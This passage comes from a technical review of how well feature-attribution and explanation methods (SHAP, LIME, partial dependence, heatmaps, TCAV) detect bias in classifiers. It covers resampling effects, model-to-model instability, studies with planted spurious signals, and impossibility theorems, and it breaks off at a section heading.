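Near Miss, an undersampling method that retains majority cases that are close to minority ones, caused the largest changes and made some models much less accurate. Every method noticeably changed the logistic regression models, while random oversampling changed XGBoost least. On one dataset, the random forest's ALE curve for a feature had a completely different shape after either kind of undersampling. PDPs and ALE curves gave similar SDD values throughout, so extrapolation probably doesn't explain the changes.

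Some of the difference that SDD detects may still come from the base rate, because on the probability scale a different base rate stretches or flattens a curve as well as moving it. For example, a straight line from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes a curve from 0.004 to 0.009 when converted to a lower base rate. The SDD between the two is about 0.056, which is large given that the study's chart for real datasets runs only to 0.07. Plotting both curves in log-odds would remove this effect for logistic regression, where a pure base-rate shift changes only the curve's height. The base rate can't explain curves that change direction, such as those the random forest produced after undersampling.

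Liu found much less change in SHAP rankings. On a German credit dataset, the rank correlation between the features' average absolute SHAP values before and after SMOTE was 0.96, and the most important features kept their order. Liu concludes that resampling distorts the scale of the predicted probabilities but leaves what the model has learned largely intact.

That is one dataset, and 30% of its cases were already in the minority class, so balancing it moves the log-odds by only 0.85, compared with 5.1 for lung cancer. SMOTE also made calibration on this dataset only slightly worse, from 0.093 to 0.100. Liu's result doesn't contradict that of Rai and colleagues, because Liu compared averages over the whole dataset, which can stay stable while individual explanations change. Rai and colleagues compared exact positions for one patient at a time.

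Other studies suggest that the effect varies between datasets. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored how stable a random forest's explanations were before and after SMOTE. On data about telecoms customers, the score barely changed, from 0.961 to 0.962. On data about staff leaving a company, where 16% of cases were positive, it fell from 0.943 to 0.770, even though the model became better at finding those who left. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) found that balancing increased disagreement among the predictions of models with nearly equal performance, but found no significant change in the order of feature importance.

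### How much equally good models disagree

These changes mean little unless we know how much explanations vary when the training mix stays the same. Correlated features are the main difficulty. If income and debt carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either and predict equally well, so a different random seed may reverse their ranking.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about this. They consider three properties of a feature ranking:

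- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model attributes more to the first.
- It is stable if it is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose one version of the model attributes more to income and another attributes more to debt. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both versions. The ranking is then unfaithful to one version, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

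The proof is short because it assumes that retraining can reverse the order, and the conflict follows directly. How often this happens has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In one dataset of breast tumours, two measures of tumour size swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. But in simulations where one of two correlated features truly mattered more, the order never changed, even at a correlation of 0.95. The theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss a large, consistent difference between two features.

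Class imbalance made the instability worse in a simulation with ten features in two groups of five. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, which gave 20 correlated pairs, and the researchers trained 30 models at each ratio:

| Ratio of classes | Pairs with an unstable order |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 7 of 20 |
| 1:3 | 19 of 20 |
| 1:5 | 20 of 20 |
| 1:10 | 20 of 20 |
| 1:20 | 20 of 20 |

Even with balanced classes, a third of the pairs had no reliable order. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a rare class provides too little information to settle which feature a model should use. The amount of information again depends partly on the number of minority cases, not only on their share. This explanation also gives a reason to expect Rai and colleagues' result, since smoking, emphysema and breathlessness often occur together, and models trained on 82 cases would have little basis for ranking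 them consistently.

Most of this variation comes from the models, not the explanation method. In a test with 30 features, 11% of feature pairs were unstable across repeated KernelSHAP runs on one neural network with 50 background records, and 4% were unstable with 200 records. When the network was retrained 20 times, 87% were unstable, and a larger background sample would do little to reduce that.

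Models such as XGBoost can also differ for another reason. Each new tree corrects the errors that remain, so a feature chosen for an early split by a tiny margin tends to keep its advantage over its near-copies. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, found that adding more trees to a single model made its rankings less reproducible. Averaging attributions over independently trained models worked much better. On the tumour data, it raised the stability score from 0.38 to 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings every time.

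### Separating the effect from the noise

A retraining test therefore needs several models for each mix:

1. Train a set of models, perhaps 25, on the original mix, each with a different seed and a fresh resample of the training records.
2. Train a second set on the rebalanced mix, with the same number of minority cases.
3. Compute errors and explanations for both sets on the same records, with the same background.
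4. If the classes' shares have changed, compare the explanations in log-odds, or correct the predictions first.
5. Measure the disagreement between models within each set, then between the two sets.

If models from different sets disagree more than models from the same set, the mix of training data has an effect. When correlated features keep switching rank from model to model, the analyst can add up their attributions and compare the totals, or report the features as tied. Averaging the attributions over each set also helps, but the average describes what this kind of model tends to learn, so an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused them still needs the attribution from the model that made the decision.

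The lender's result easily passes this test. Across resamples of the original loans, the pooled prediction for irregular income varies by about 0.9 points around 26.5%. After rebalancing, it varies around 14%, by about 1.2 points if the lender weights the groups and 1.5 points if it discards loans. The 12.5-point drop is far larger than any of this variation. Adding the group as a feature and retraining removes the errors for both groups under either mix, which shows that the missing feature is the part of the cause the lender can fix.

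## How well explanations reveal a bias nobody has named

Retraining can test a cause only after someone has suspected it. The lender rebalanced its two groups because it already knew about seasonal workers, and a hospital can correct for chest drains only if somebody has thought of them. Explanations can be good for confirming a suspected bias but poor for discovering an unknown one. An auditor can confirm a bias by picking cases where it should appear and checking whether the explanations show it. Discovering one requires the auditor to look through explanations of ordinary cases, notice something odd and work out what it means.

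### Snow in the wolf photographs

The best-known evidence that explanations can reveal a bias nobody has named comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

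The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
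|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much, because no control group took a second look at the photographs without them. The two mistakes also pointed towards snow, which is easy to see and name, and 12 students had mentioned it from the predictions alone.

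Another experiment in the same paper is closer to real discovery. It compared the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained after the researchers had removed many of those words. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of both versions and were good at picking the one that would work better in the real world. Other participants marked words they thought the original classifier should not use, without being told which words were the problem. Retraining without the marked words made the classifier more accurate on the websites.

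These people had some help, because the task implied that something might be wrong and every item in an explanation was a word whose relevance to religion anyone could judge.

### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more systematic test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they planted a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

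They then checked whether the models relied on the signal. They added it to images that lacked it and that the model had not put in the linked class, and counted how many switched to that class. They classed a model as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for any of the three signals.

The four attribution methods in the test produce heatmaps from gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change with a small change in each pixel. None of them is LIME or SHAP. The researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

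| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's heatmap and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's heatmap and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' heatmaps, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| The two models' heatmaps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

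The first row shows how well the heatmaps confirm a bias that an auditor already suspects. On images that contain the tag, they mostly highlight it. The second row measures false alarms, and its scores are not much lower, although the clean model barely responds to the tag. For dog photographs, the clean model's gradient heatmap resembled the tag more closely than the reliant model's did (0.76 against 0.71). So a heatmap that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the model depends on it.

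All four methods failed on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. On the hand X-rays, the scores in the first row fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. A heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the blur is what matters.

The last row represents the search for an unknown bias, because an auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two models' heatmaps look alike on those images, nothing will alert the auditor. They conclude that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown signal.

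They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But the user has to think of the concept first. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for reliant and clean models were not significantly different. One extension of TCAV finds candidate concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

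### Two hundred participants

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the other. The participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or predictions alone. The table gives the median ratings.

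| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants rejected the reliant model only when they were given TCAV with a warning. Adebayo and colleagues interpret this to mean that all the methods fail when the signal is unknown.

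That reading is a little too harsh. Among people who had received no warning, the median rating for the reliant model was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without explanations, while the median for the clean model stayed at 4. A drop from "probably" (4) to undecided (3) would be useful in an audit if it led someone to investigate. With influential training images, however, ratings were 3 for both models, which looks like general caution.

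The evidence that heatmaps help is still weak. The paper reports that the heatmap group's ratings differed significantly for the clean model too, even though the medians are equal, so heatmaps may have shifted ratings in general. A lower rating also doesn't show that the participant had found the signal.

The heatmap comparisons raise a similar doubt. On images without the tag, the reliant and clean models produced rather different heatmaps under three of the four methods, with similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule. Only Guided Backprop's heatmaps were as similar as the paper's conclusion suggests.

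But an auditor usually has no clean model to compare with the one being audited. The numbers also lack a baseline, because two clean models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. The blur results suggest that retraining explains part of the difference. For the same three methods, similarity on images without blur was between 0.24 and 0.29, lower than for the tag. If lower similarity meant that a bias was easier to discover, the invisible blur would be easier to discover than the visible tag.

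### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this study in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* with a test that replaces the human auditor with a classifier. The classifier receives a single explanation and predicts whether it came from a reliant or a clean model. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

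For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. This solves the baseline problem because the classifier has to separate two populations of models and can't succeed by relying on the quirks of one pair.

With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. It also beat chance on images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes the signal had never affected. On the second dataset, its accuracy on those images was at least 98%, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps that would help a person tell the two kinds of model apart.

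They also found a flaw in the earlier similarity measures. They made artificial heatmaps for an ideal method, which highlights exactly the right area, and for a useless one, which outputs pure noise. The similarity score for a known signal was 1.00 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.97 for the noise. The divergence scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The similarity scores varied much more than this on the X-rays, so the measure still had some use there, but its absolute values are hard to interpret.

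The reply establishes that heatmaps contain information about reliance on a spurious signal, but not that an auditor could use them to discover an unknown one. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 models they had already sorted into reliant and clean for one particular signal, which required knowing what the signal was. According to the study, human observers often can't identify the information. A near-perfect score on unaffected images may also mean that the classifier recognised some general trace of training on altered data, which would reveal little about what the model had learned from the signal.

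### Whether explanations track the amount of skew

The planted signals were either present or absent, whereas Tong and Kagal (2020) varied the skew by degrees in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. They trained five versions of a model to distinguish doctors from nurses, changing the share of men among the doctors from 100% to 0% and giving the nurses the reverse mix. If explanations measure bias, they should show more of it as the skew grows.

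One method was Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Tong and Kagal examined 200 explanations for each model by hand and counted those that focused on the face, head, hair or gendered headwear. The other method was TCAV, for which they measured how much more strongly each class depended on one sex than on the other. They compared both with the actual gap in accuracy between the people whom the skew favoured and the rest:

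| Men to women among training doctors | Accuracy gap | Grad-CAM explanations suggesting bias | TCAV difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 points | 19% | 44.0 points |
| 3:1 | 3.7 points | 20% | 37.5 points |
| 1:1 | 2.0 points | 16% | 6.5 points |
| 1:3 | 9.2 points | 18% | 32.5 points |
| 0:1 | 25.9 points | 19% | 34.5 points |

(For the balanced model, the paper's own accuracy figures for the four subgroups give a gap of 4.0 points, not 2.0. This doesn't affect the comparison with the extreme mixes.)

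The Grad-CAM column varies little. The largest difference, between 16% and 20%, is eight explanations out of 200, about what chance would produce. An auditor who saw only the balanced model's explanations would find 32 that focused on the head or face and might well report a bias. TCAV did separate the balanced model from the others, but its scores were nearly the same for a mild skew that lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and for severe ones that lowered it by 19 or 26.

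A third measure tracked the accuracy gap more closely. It compared how often predictions were wrong in each subgroup when their explanations suggested bias. But to calculate it, the auditor needs to know each person's sex and the right answer, which is enough to measure the gap directly without explanations.

In another test, Tong and Kagal trained a model on images of basketball and volleyball players that were skewed by both sex and jersey colour. Most explanations highlighted the jersey and shorts, and the effect of sex was hard to estimate. A strong bias can therefore hide a weaker one. They conclude that explanations can reveal only very strong biases, and that examining them takes about as much work as labelling the images for an ordinary audit.

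### Patterns that come from the method

An odd pattern may also come from the explanation method rather than the training data. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with text that contained nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks, gave them random labels, and trained two language models on them. As expected, the models did no better than chance. The researchers then applied six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and recorded which item in each sequence had the highest attribution.

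If a method had no systematic preference, each of the 20 positions would come first in about 5% of sequences. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text and reached 0.66 in one experiment, where LIME scored 0.07. Across all the experiments, LIME's scores for position ranged from 0.03 to 0.24 and the SHAP version's from 0.10 to 0.26. Some methods also preferred certain words or punctuation marks.

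Some of this unevenness may come from the models, since a model trained on random labels can still happen to give more weight to some positions. But the methods disagreed about the same model, so the model can't be the only cause. In every experiment with random labels, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' also spread its choices least evenly. If only one method gives a striking result, an auditor should suspect that method first.

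The experiment also suggests a check that works for any kind of data. The developer shuffles the labels, retrains the model and computes the explanations again. If the suspicious pattern is still there, it doesn't come from a link between the features and the labels.

### People reading explanations of tabular models

Lenders and hospitals mostly use tables of named features, but fewer studies have tested explanations of this kind of data with people. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran the largest such study considered here, with 818 participants, mostly non-experts. Each participant saw seven loan scenarios with explanations. The model used five features, including sex, and in a test set it approved 24% of men but 1.4% of women. One scenario paired a man and a woman who were identical in every other feature, and the model approved only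 one of them.

Participants answered questions about whether the model was fair and whether it used discriminating factors. Perceived bias averaged 14.2 with LIME, and 15.0 or 12.6 with SHAP, depending on the type of chart. It was lowest, at 10.5, with ICE curves, which showed how one applicant's prediction would change as each feature changed. Participants also understood the model less well from these curves and trusted it more. Adding explicit numbers to the curves improved understanding considerably and raised perceived bias slightly.

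In a follow-up, some participants saw the unfair model and others saw a version constrained to approve men and women at similar rates. Participants rated the constrained model as less biased, but only by 0.33 standard deviations. If ratings were normally distributed, a random person who saw the unfair model would give a higher bias rating than a random person who saw the constrained one about 59% of the time. If there were no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

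Replacing a simple chart with a more complex one that included the curves lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations, even though the model was the same. People who expected to get a loan, or who agreed that they shouldn't get one, perceived 0.98 standard deviations less bias.

This test was also easy because every chart listed sex as a feature and the questions were about discrimination. Some participants considered even the constrained model discriminatory because sex was listed, a different kind of false alarm from those in the heatmap study. Participants would have had fewer cues to suspect bias if the model had used a proxy such as occupation instead.

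Explanations can do better when people know which bias to look for. In a small study of models that detect hate speech, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked annotators to rate how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. With some explanation methods, including one that removes words and records the change in the prediction, the ratings correlated well with the measured unfairness of individual predictions. Because the annotators were told which bias to rate, the study did not test whether explanations help people find an unknown one.

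Experts may not be much better at spotting a model's mistakes. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but several made them more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater with conditional Shapley values than with no explanation. They were 11% greater with marginal values, a difference that could be due to chance.

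The accuracy results are imprecise. With the best version, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly be anywhere from 20% lower to 70% higher than without explanations. The analysts also judged cases one at a time rather than auditing the model, so even someone who handled each case well could have missed a bias across many cases. Still, auditors may stop looking too soon if explanations make them more confident but no more accurate. In an earlier experiment on tabular data by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, people had trouble finding the mistakes of a simple model of house prices even when they could see all its coefficients.

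### How far the image results carry over to tables

None of these studies planted an unnamed bias in tabular data and asked auditors to find it with SHAP or partial dependence plots. Physicians recognised the asthma problem in a risk curve, which shows that such discoveries happen but not how often such problems go unnoticed. Adebayo and colleagues say their findings may not hold for other kinds of data. They cite Bastings and colleagues' work on text, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task and the signal.

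Some of the problems with images should be milder in tables. A heatmap highlights a region, and the viewer has to guess what in that region the model used, whereas a table's features have names. An auditor who had never thought about file codes could still notice one near the top of a SHAP ranking, just as LIME's users noticed "Posting". The false alarms from heatmaps also have no direct equivalent in marginal SHAP, which gives exactly zero to a feature the model doesn't use. Conditional SHAP and LIME don't guarantee this.

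An auditor can still miss a bias by looking at the wrong cases. Suppose one branch of a bank puts a code on 5% of its loan files, the code has nothing to do with repayment, and a model adds 40 points to the predicted risk of any file that has it. With all the files as background, marginal SHAP attributes +38 points to the code on those files and −2 points on the others. An auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has a 36% chance of seeing only the small values. The code's average absolute attribution is only 3.8 points, which may rank below several ordinary features. A partial dependence plot for the code rises by the full 40 points whichever files the auditor uses. Plotting every feature, including low-ranked ones, is therefore an easy way to look for rare signals.

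Tabular data has equivalents of blur. If 20 correlated features each carry a little information about a person's group membership, their individual attributions may be too small to attract attention. A missing feature, as in the pooled lending model, is even harder to detect. That model's explanations show only that irregular income raises the predicted risk, which any loan officer would expect, so the auditor has no reason to suspect an error.

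An organisation that relies on explanations for discovery can measure how well its own auditors do:

1. Train several clean models and several with a planted bias, such as a meaningless code, altered labels for one group, or a missing feature.
2. Check that each planted bias really changes predictions or errors on separate records.
3. Give auditors the explanations without telling them which models have a bias or what kind it might be.
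4. Ask them to name the problem as well as rate the model.
5. Have other auditors review the same models without explanations.

How often auditors flag clean models matters as much as how often they flag biased ones. Suppose they flag 80% of the biased models but also 60% of the clean ones, and one model in ten has a serious bias. Of every 100 models, they would flag 8 biased and 54 clean ones, so only 13% of their warnings would be right. If they flagged 10% of the clean models instead, 47% of their warnings would be right.

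## What the explanations show about a model's reasoning

An auditor who notices a large attribution or a steep curve still has to decide what it means, and the obvious reading is often stronger than the evidence. With all 10,000 loans as background, SHAP credits irregular income with +7.6 points of a seasonal worker's predicted risk under the group-aware model. A reader could draw any of these conclusions, listed from weakest to strongest:

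| Claim about irregular income | Evidence it needs | Does it hold here? |
|---|---|---|
| It helps account for the gap between this prediction and a reference | The attribution, the background data and their average prediction | Yes |
| Changing it would change this prediction | The model's prediction for the same record with regular income | No, the prediction stays at 10% |
| The model uses it | Predictions for many records with only income changed | Yes, for group A |
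| It causes defaults | An experiment, or records plus knowledge of what else affects income and default | Not established |
| The model treats it as a reason, as a loan officer would | Tests on cases where the officer's reason doesn't apply, and evidence about the model's internal calculations | Not established |

A strong claim can hold where a weaker one fails. The group-aware model uses income, but changing this applicant's income would make no difference.

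### What an attribution implies about changing a feature

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion follows in general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, and SHAP has both:

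- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background data. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
- A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For an additive model, these properties together determine the attribution of feature j completely:

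φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the background data.

The first term depends on the applicant, but the second depends on everyone in the background data, including people very unlike the applicant. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change and still produce the same attribution.

Suppose a lender's model uses only monthly debt payments. The applicant pays $500 a month. Half of the background borrowers also pay $500, and the other half pay $1,000. Here are three possible models:

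| Predicted risk | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At $400 | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| At $500 (the applicant) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| At $600 | 14% | 10% | 14% |
| At $1,000 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Background average | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Attribution of debt payments | −4 points | −4 points | +4 points |

Paying off some debt would lower this applicant's predicted risk under model 1 and raise it under model 2, yet the two models' attributions are identical. Models 1 and 3 treat everyone who pays between $400 and $600 alike, but their attributions have opposite signs.

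Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in a flexible enough class of models, any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any value of the attribution. The class is flexible enough if it includes functions made of a few straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The feature must also vary continuously or take more than a few values, and some background records must lie outside the range in question.

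The theorem expresses this as the limit of a test. Suppose a user looks at the attributions and decides whether risk rises or falls with debt payments near the applicant. The test's specificity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when it does rise, and its sensitivity is the probability that they answer "falls" when it does fall. Both refer to the worst case among all the models in the class. The theorem states that

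specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The proof uses pairs like models 1 and 2, which have the same attributions, so the user must treat them the same way. If the user answers "falls" with probability h, they are right about model 2 with probability h and about model 1 with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total as for someone who tosses a coin without looking at the attributions.

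A worst-case result does not show how often SHAP misleads people about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also examine models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and report that the SHAP attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the model's slope there at least a quarter of the time. This figure depends on the background data. With n = 2, the signs differ for 31% of models if x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75 in the background data, but for only 2% if every background value of x is 0.8.

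The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could reveal the direction of a feature's effect or the output's unusual sensitivity to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

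The test of direction underrates SHAP because it uses only the sign and size of the attribution, which aren't enough to identify the slope even for a linear model. If risk rises by 2 points for every $100 of debt payments, SHAP gives a negative attribution to everyone who pays less than the average, so the sign matches the slope for only about half the borrowers. A user who also knew each borrower's payments and the average could recover the slope exactly by dividing the attribution by the difference between them. The poor scores are better evidence that people often misread SHAP values than that the values lack information.

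### Which models escape, and what to do about the rest

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because their slope is the same everywhere, so a user who knows the model is linear can work out the slope from one attribution. Limiting how steeply a model's output can change isn't enough to avoid the theorem, because the proof also works with gentle slopes. The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's original models either, because their features take only two values.

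Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with a class of possible models and first keep those that match the known prediction, then narrow this set to those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels.

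By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. This is partly because SHAP compresses so much. With ten features, it reduces averages of the model's predictions for 1,023 sets of known features to ten numbers. Another reason is that a deep tree's predictions for other people can change without changing those averages.

The standard is demanding. SHAP also fails it for additive models whose curves are deep trees, although each SHAP value then equals the height of a feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. That is correct and useful information about this applicant, but it doesn't limit what the model does for people with other feature values. Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from such explanations, but they are right that one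 explanation is poor evidence about other cases. They suggest that developers also guarantee that explanations change only slowly around the case, and they prove that this guarantee makes gradient explanations informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, which is to define the question precisely and then query the model. To learn whether a feature affects the prediction within some range, the auditor can try n random values in that range and check whether any of them changes the output. If the feature has no effect there, this test never gives a false alarm. For a change of at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, they give the probability of detection as

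1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. A spike of height ε is at least 2ε/L wide, so the formula gives the chance that at least one query lands on it. If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the change is 0.01, five queries detect it 92% of the time. Ten features that vary together need about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%, because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

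One more query to the model, with the seasonal worker's type of income switched to regular, is enough to show how income type affects this worker's prediction. An ICE curve is a series of such queries, so it shows this effect better than any attribution.

### Models that agree on every real record

Two models can also give the same prediction for everyone in the data but receive different SHAP values. Suppose every borrower with irregular income lacks an employer's reference and every borrower with regular income has one. Three models all predict 26.5% for borrowers with irregular income and no reference, and 10% for the others. They differ only on combinations that never occur:

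| | Uses income only | Uses reference only | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for irregular income with a reference | 26.5% | 10% | 60% |
| Prediction for regular income without a reference | 10% | 26.5% | 10% |
| SHAP value of irregular income | +12.7 points | 0 | +25.6 points |
| SHAP value of the missing reference | 0 | +12.7 points | −12.9 points |

The SHAP values are for a borrower with irregular income and no reference. Because 77% of the background borrowers have a reference, marginal SHAP relies heavily on predictions for people with irregular income and a reference, who don't exist. Hiabu and colleagues note that this can happen to any two models that match only where there are data. Günther and colleagues use a similar case, in which two features are always equal, to show that SHAP can be uninformative even about simple functions.

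Conditional SHAP would split the 12.7 points equally between the two features for all three models, so for two of them it would again assign points to a feature the model does not use.

The marginal values correctly describe three different functions. But nothing in the training data led the third model to predict 60% for anyone, so its −12.9 points don't reflect anything it learned about references. Before interpreting such a number, an auditor should check how many real records have the feature combinations used to calculate it. A statement that "the model uses income" also applies only to the version studied, since a retrained model may rely on a correlated feature instead.

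### Features that help without predicting the outcome

A feature that is unrelated to the outcome can still improve a model's predictions. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part of each reading that age accounts for. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

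Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the risk of disease depends only on how far the reading is above normal. The ideal model uses the score

blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age.

If the average patient is 50 years old with a blood pressure reading of 125, a 70-year-old with a normal reading of 135 gets a SHAP value of +10 for blood pressure and −10 for age. The partial dependence plot for age slopes steadily down. But the disease and high scores are equally common at every age, so it would be wrong to conclude that old age protects against the disease or that the model favours older patients.

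This example also shows that "changing a feature" can mean two things. Typing a higher age into the patient's record would lower the score. If the patient actually grew older, their normal blood pressure would rise too, and the score would stay the same.

A suppressor's weight can be as large as that of the feature it corrects. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one feature is the outcome, coded as +1 or −1, plus random noise. A second feature contains only noise, which has a correlation of c with the noise in the first. The best linear model gives the second feature −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises. If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the second feature gets slightly more weight than the first, ignoring the sign, even though it has no information about the outcome. Including the second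 feature raises the model's accuracy from 87% to 97%. A common check on explanations, removing a feature to see whether performance falls, would therefore confirm that the suppressor is important.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. In the first example, blood pressure is a collider because age and the disease both influence it. Among all patients, age is unrelated to the disease. But if two patients have the same blood pressure, the older one is less likely to have the disease, because age accounts for more of the reading. The model has learned this real relationship among patients with equal readings, and SHAP and the plot reproduce it.

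Suppressors matter for bias audits because a protected attribute can be one. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict work performance, or to correct another measurement for an irrelevant difference between the sexes. In the second case, removing sex from the model would leave that difference uncorrected. Group membership in the lending example isn't a suppressor, because the groups' overall default rates differ, but removing it from the group-aware model did similar damage.

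Haufe and colleagues regard suppressors as evidence that current methods are inadequate. They argue that a feature should receive a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, a condition that LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots all violate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also requires such an association before calling a feature important. This rule is sensible for someone looking for causes of a disease, but an attribution of zero for age would be false as a description of how the model calculates its score.

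An auditor can keep the attribution and separately check whether the feature by itself is associated with the outcome. If it isn't, the feature may be a suppressor, or it may predict the outcome only in combination with another feature. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two independent conditions is present, and each is present in half of the cases, neither condition predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that attributions also fail to distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both a feature and the outcome. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know how the data was generated.

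### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

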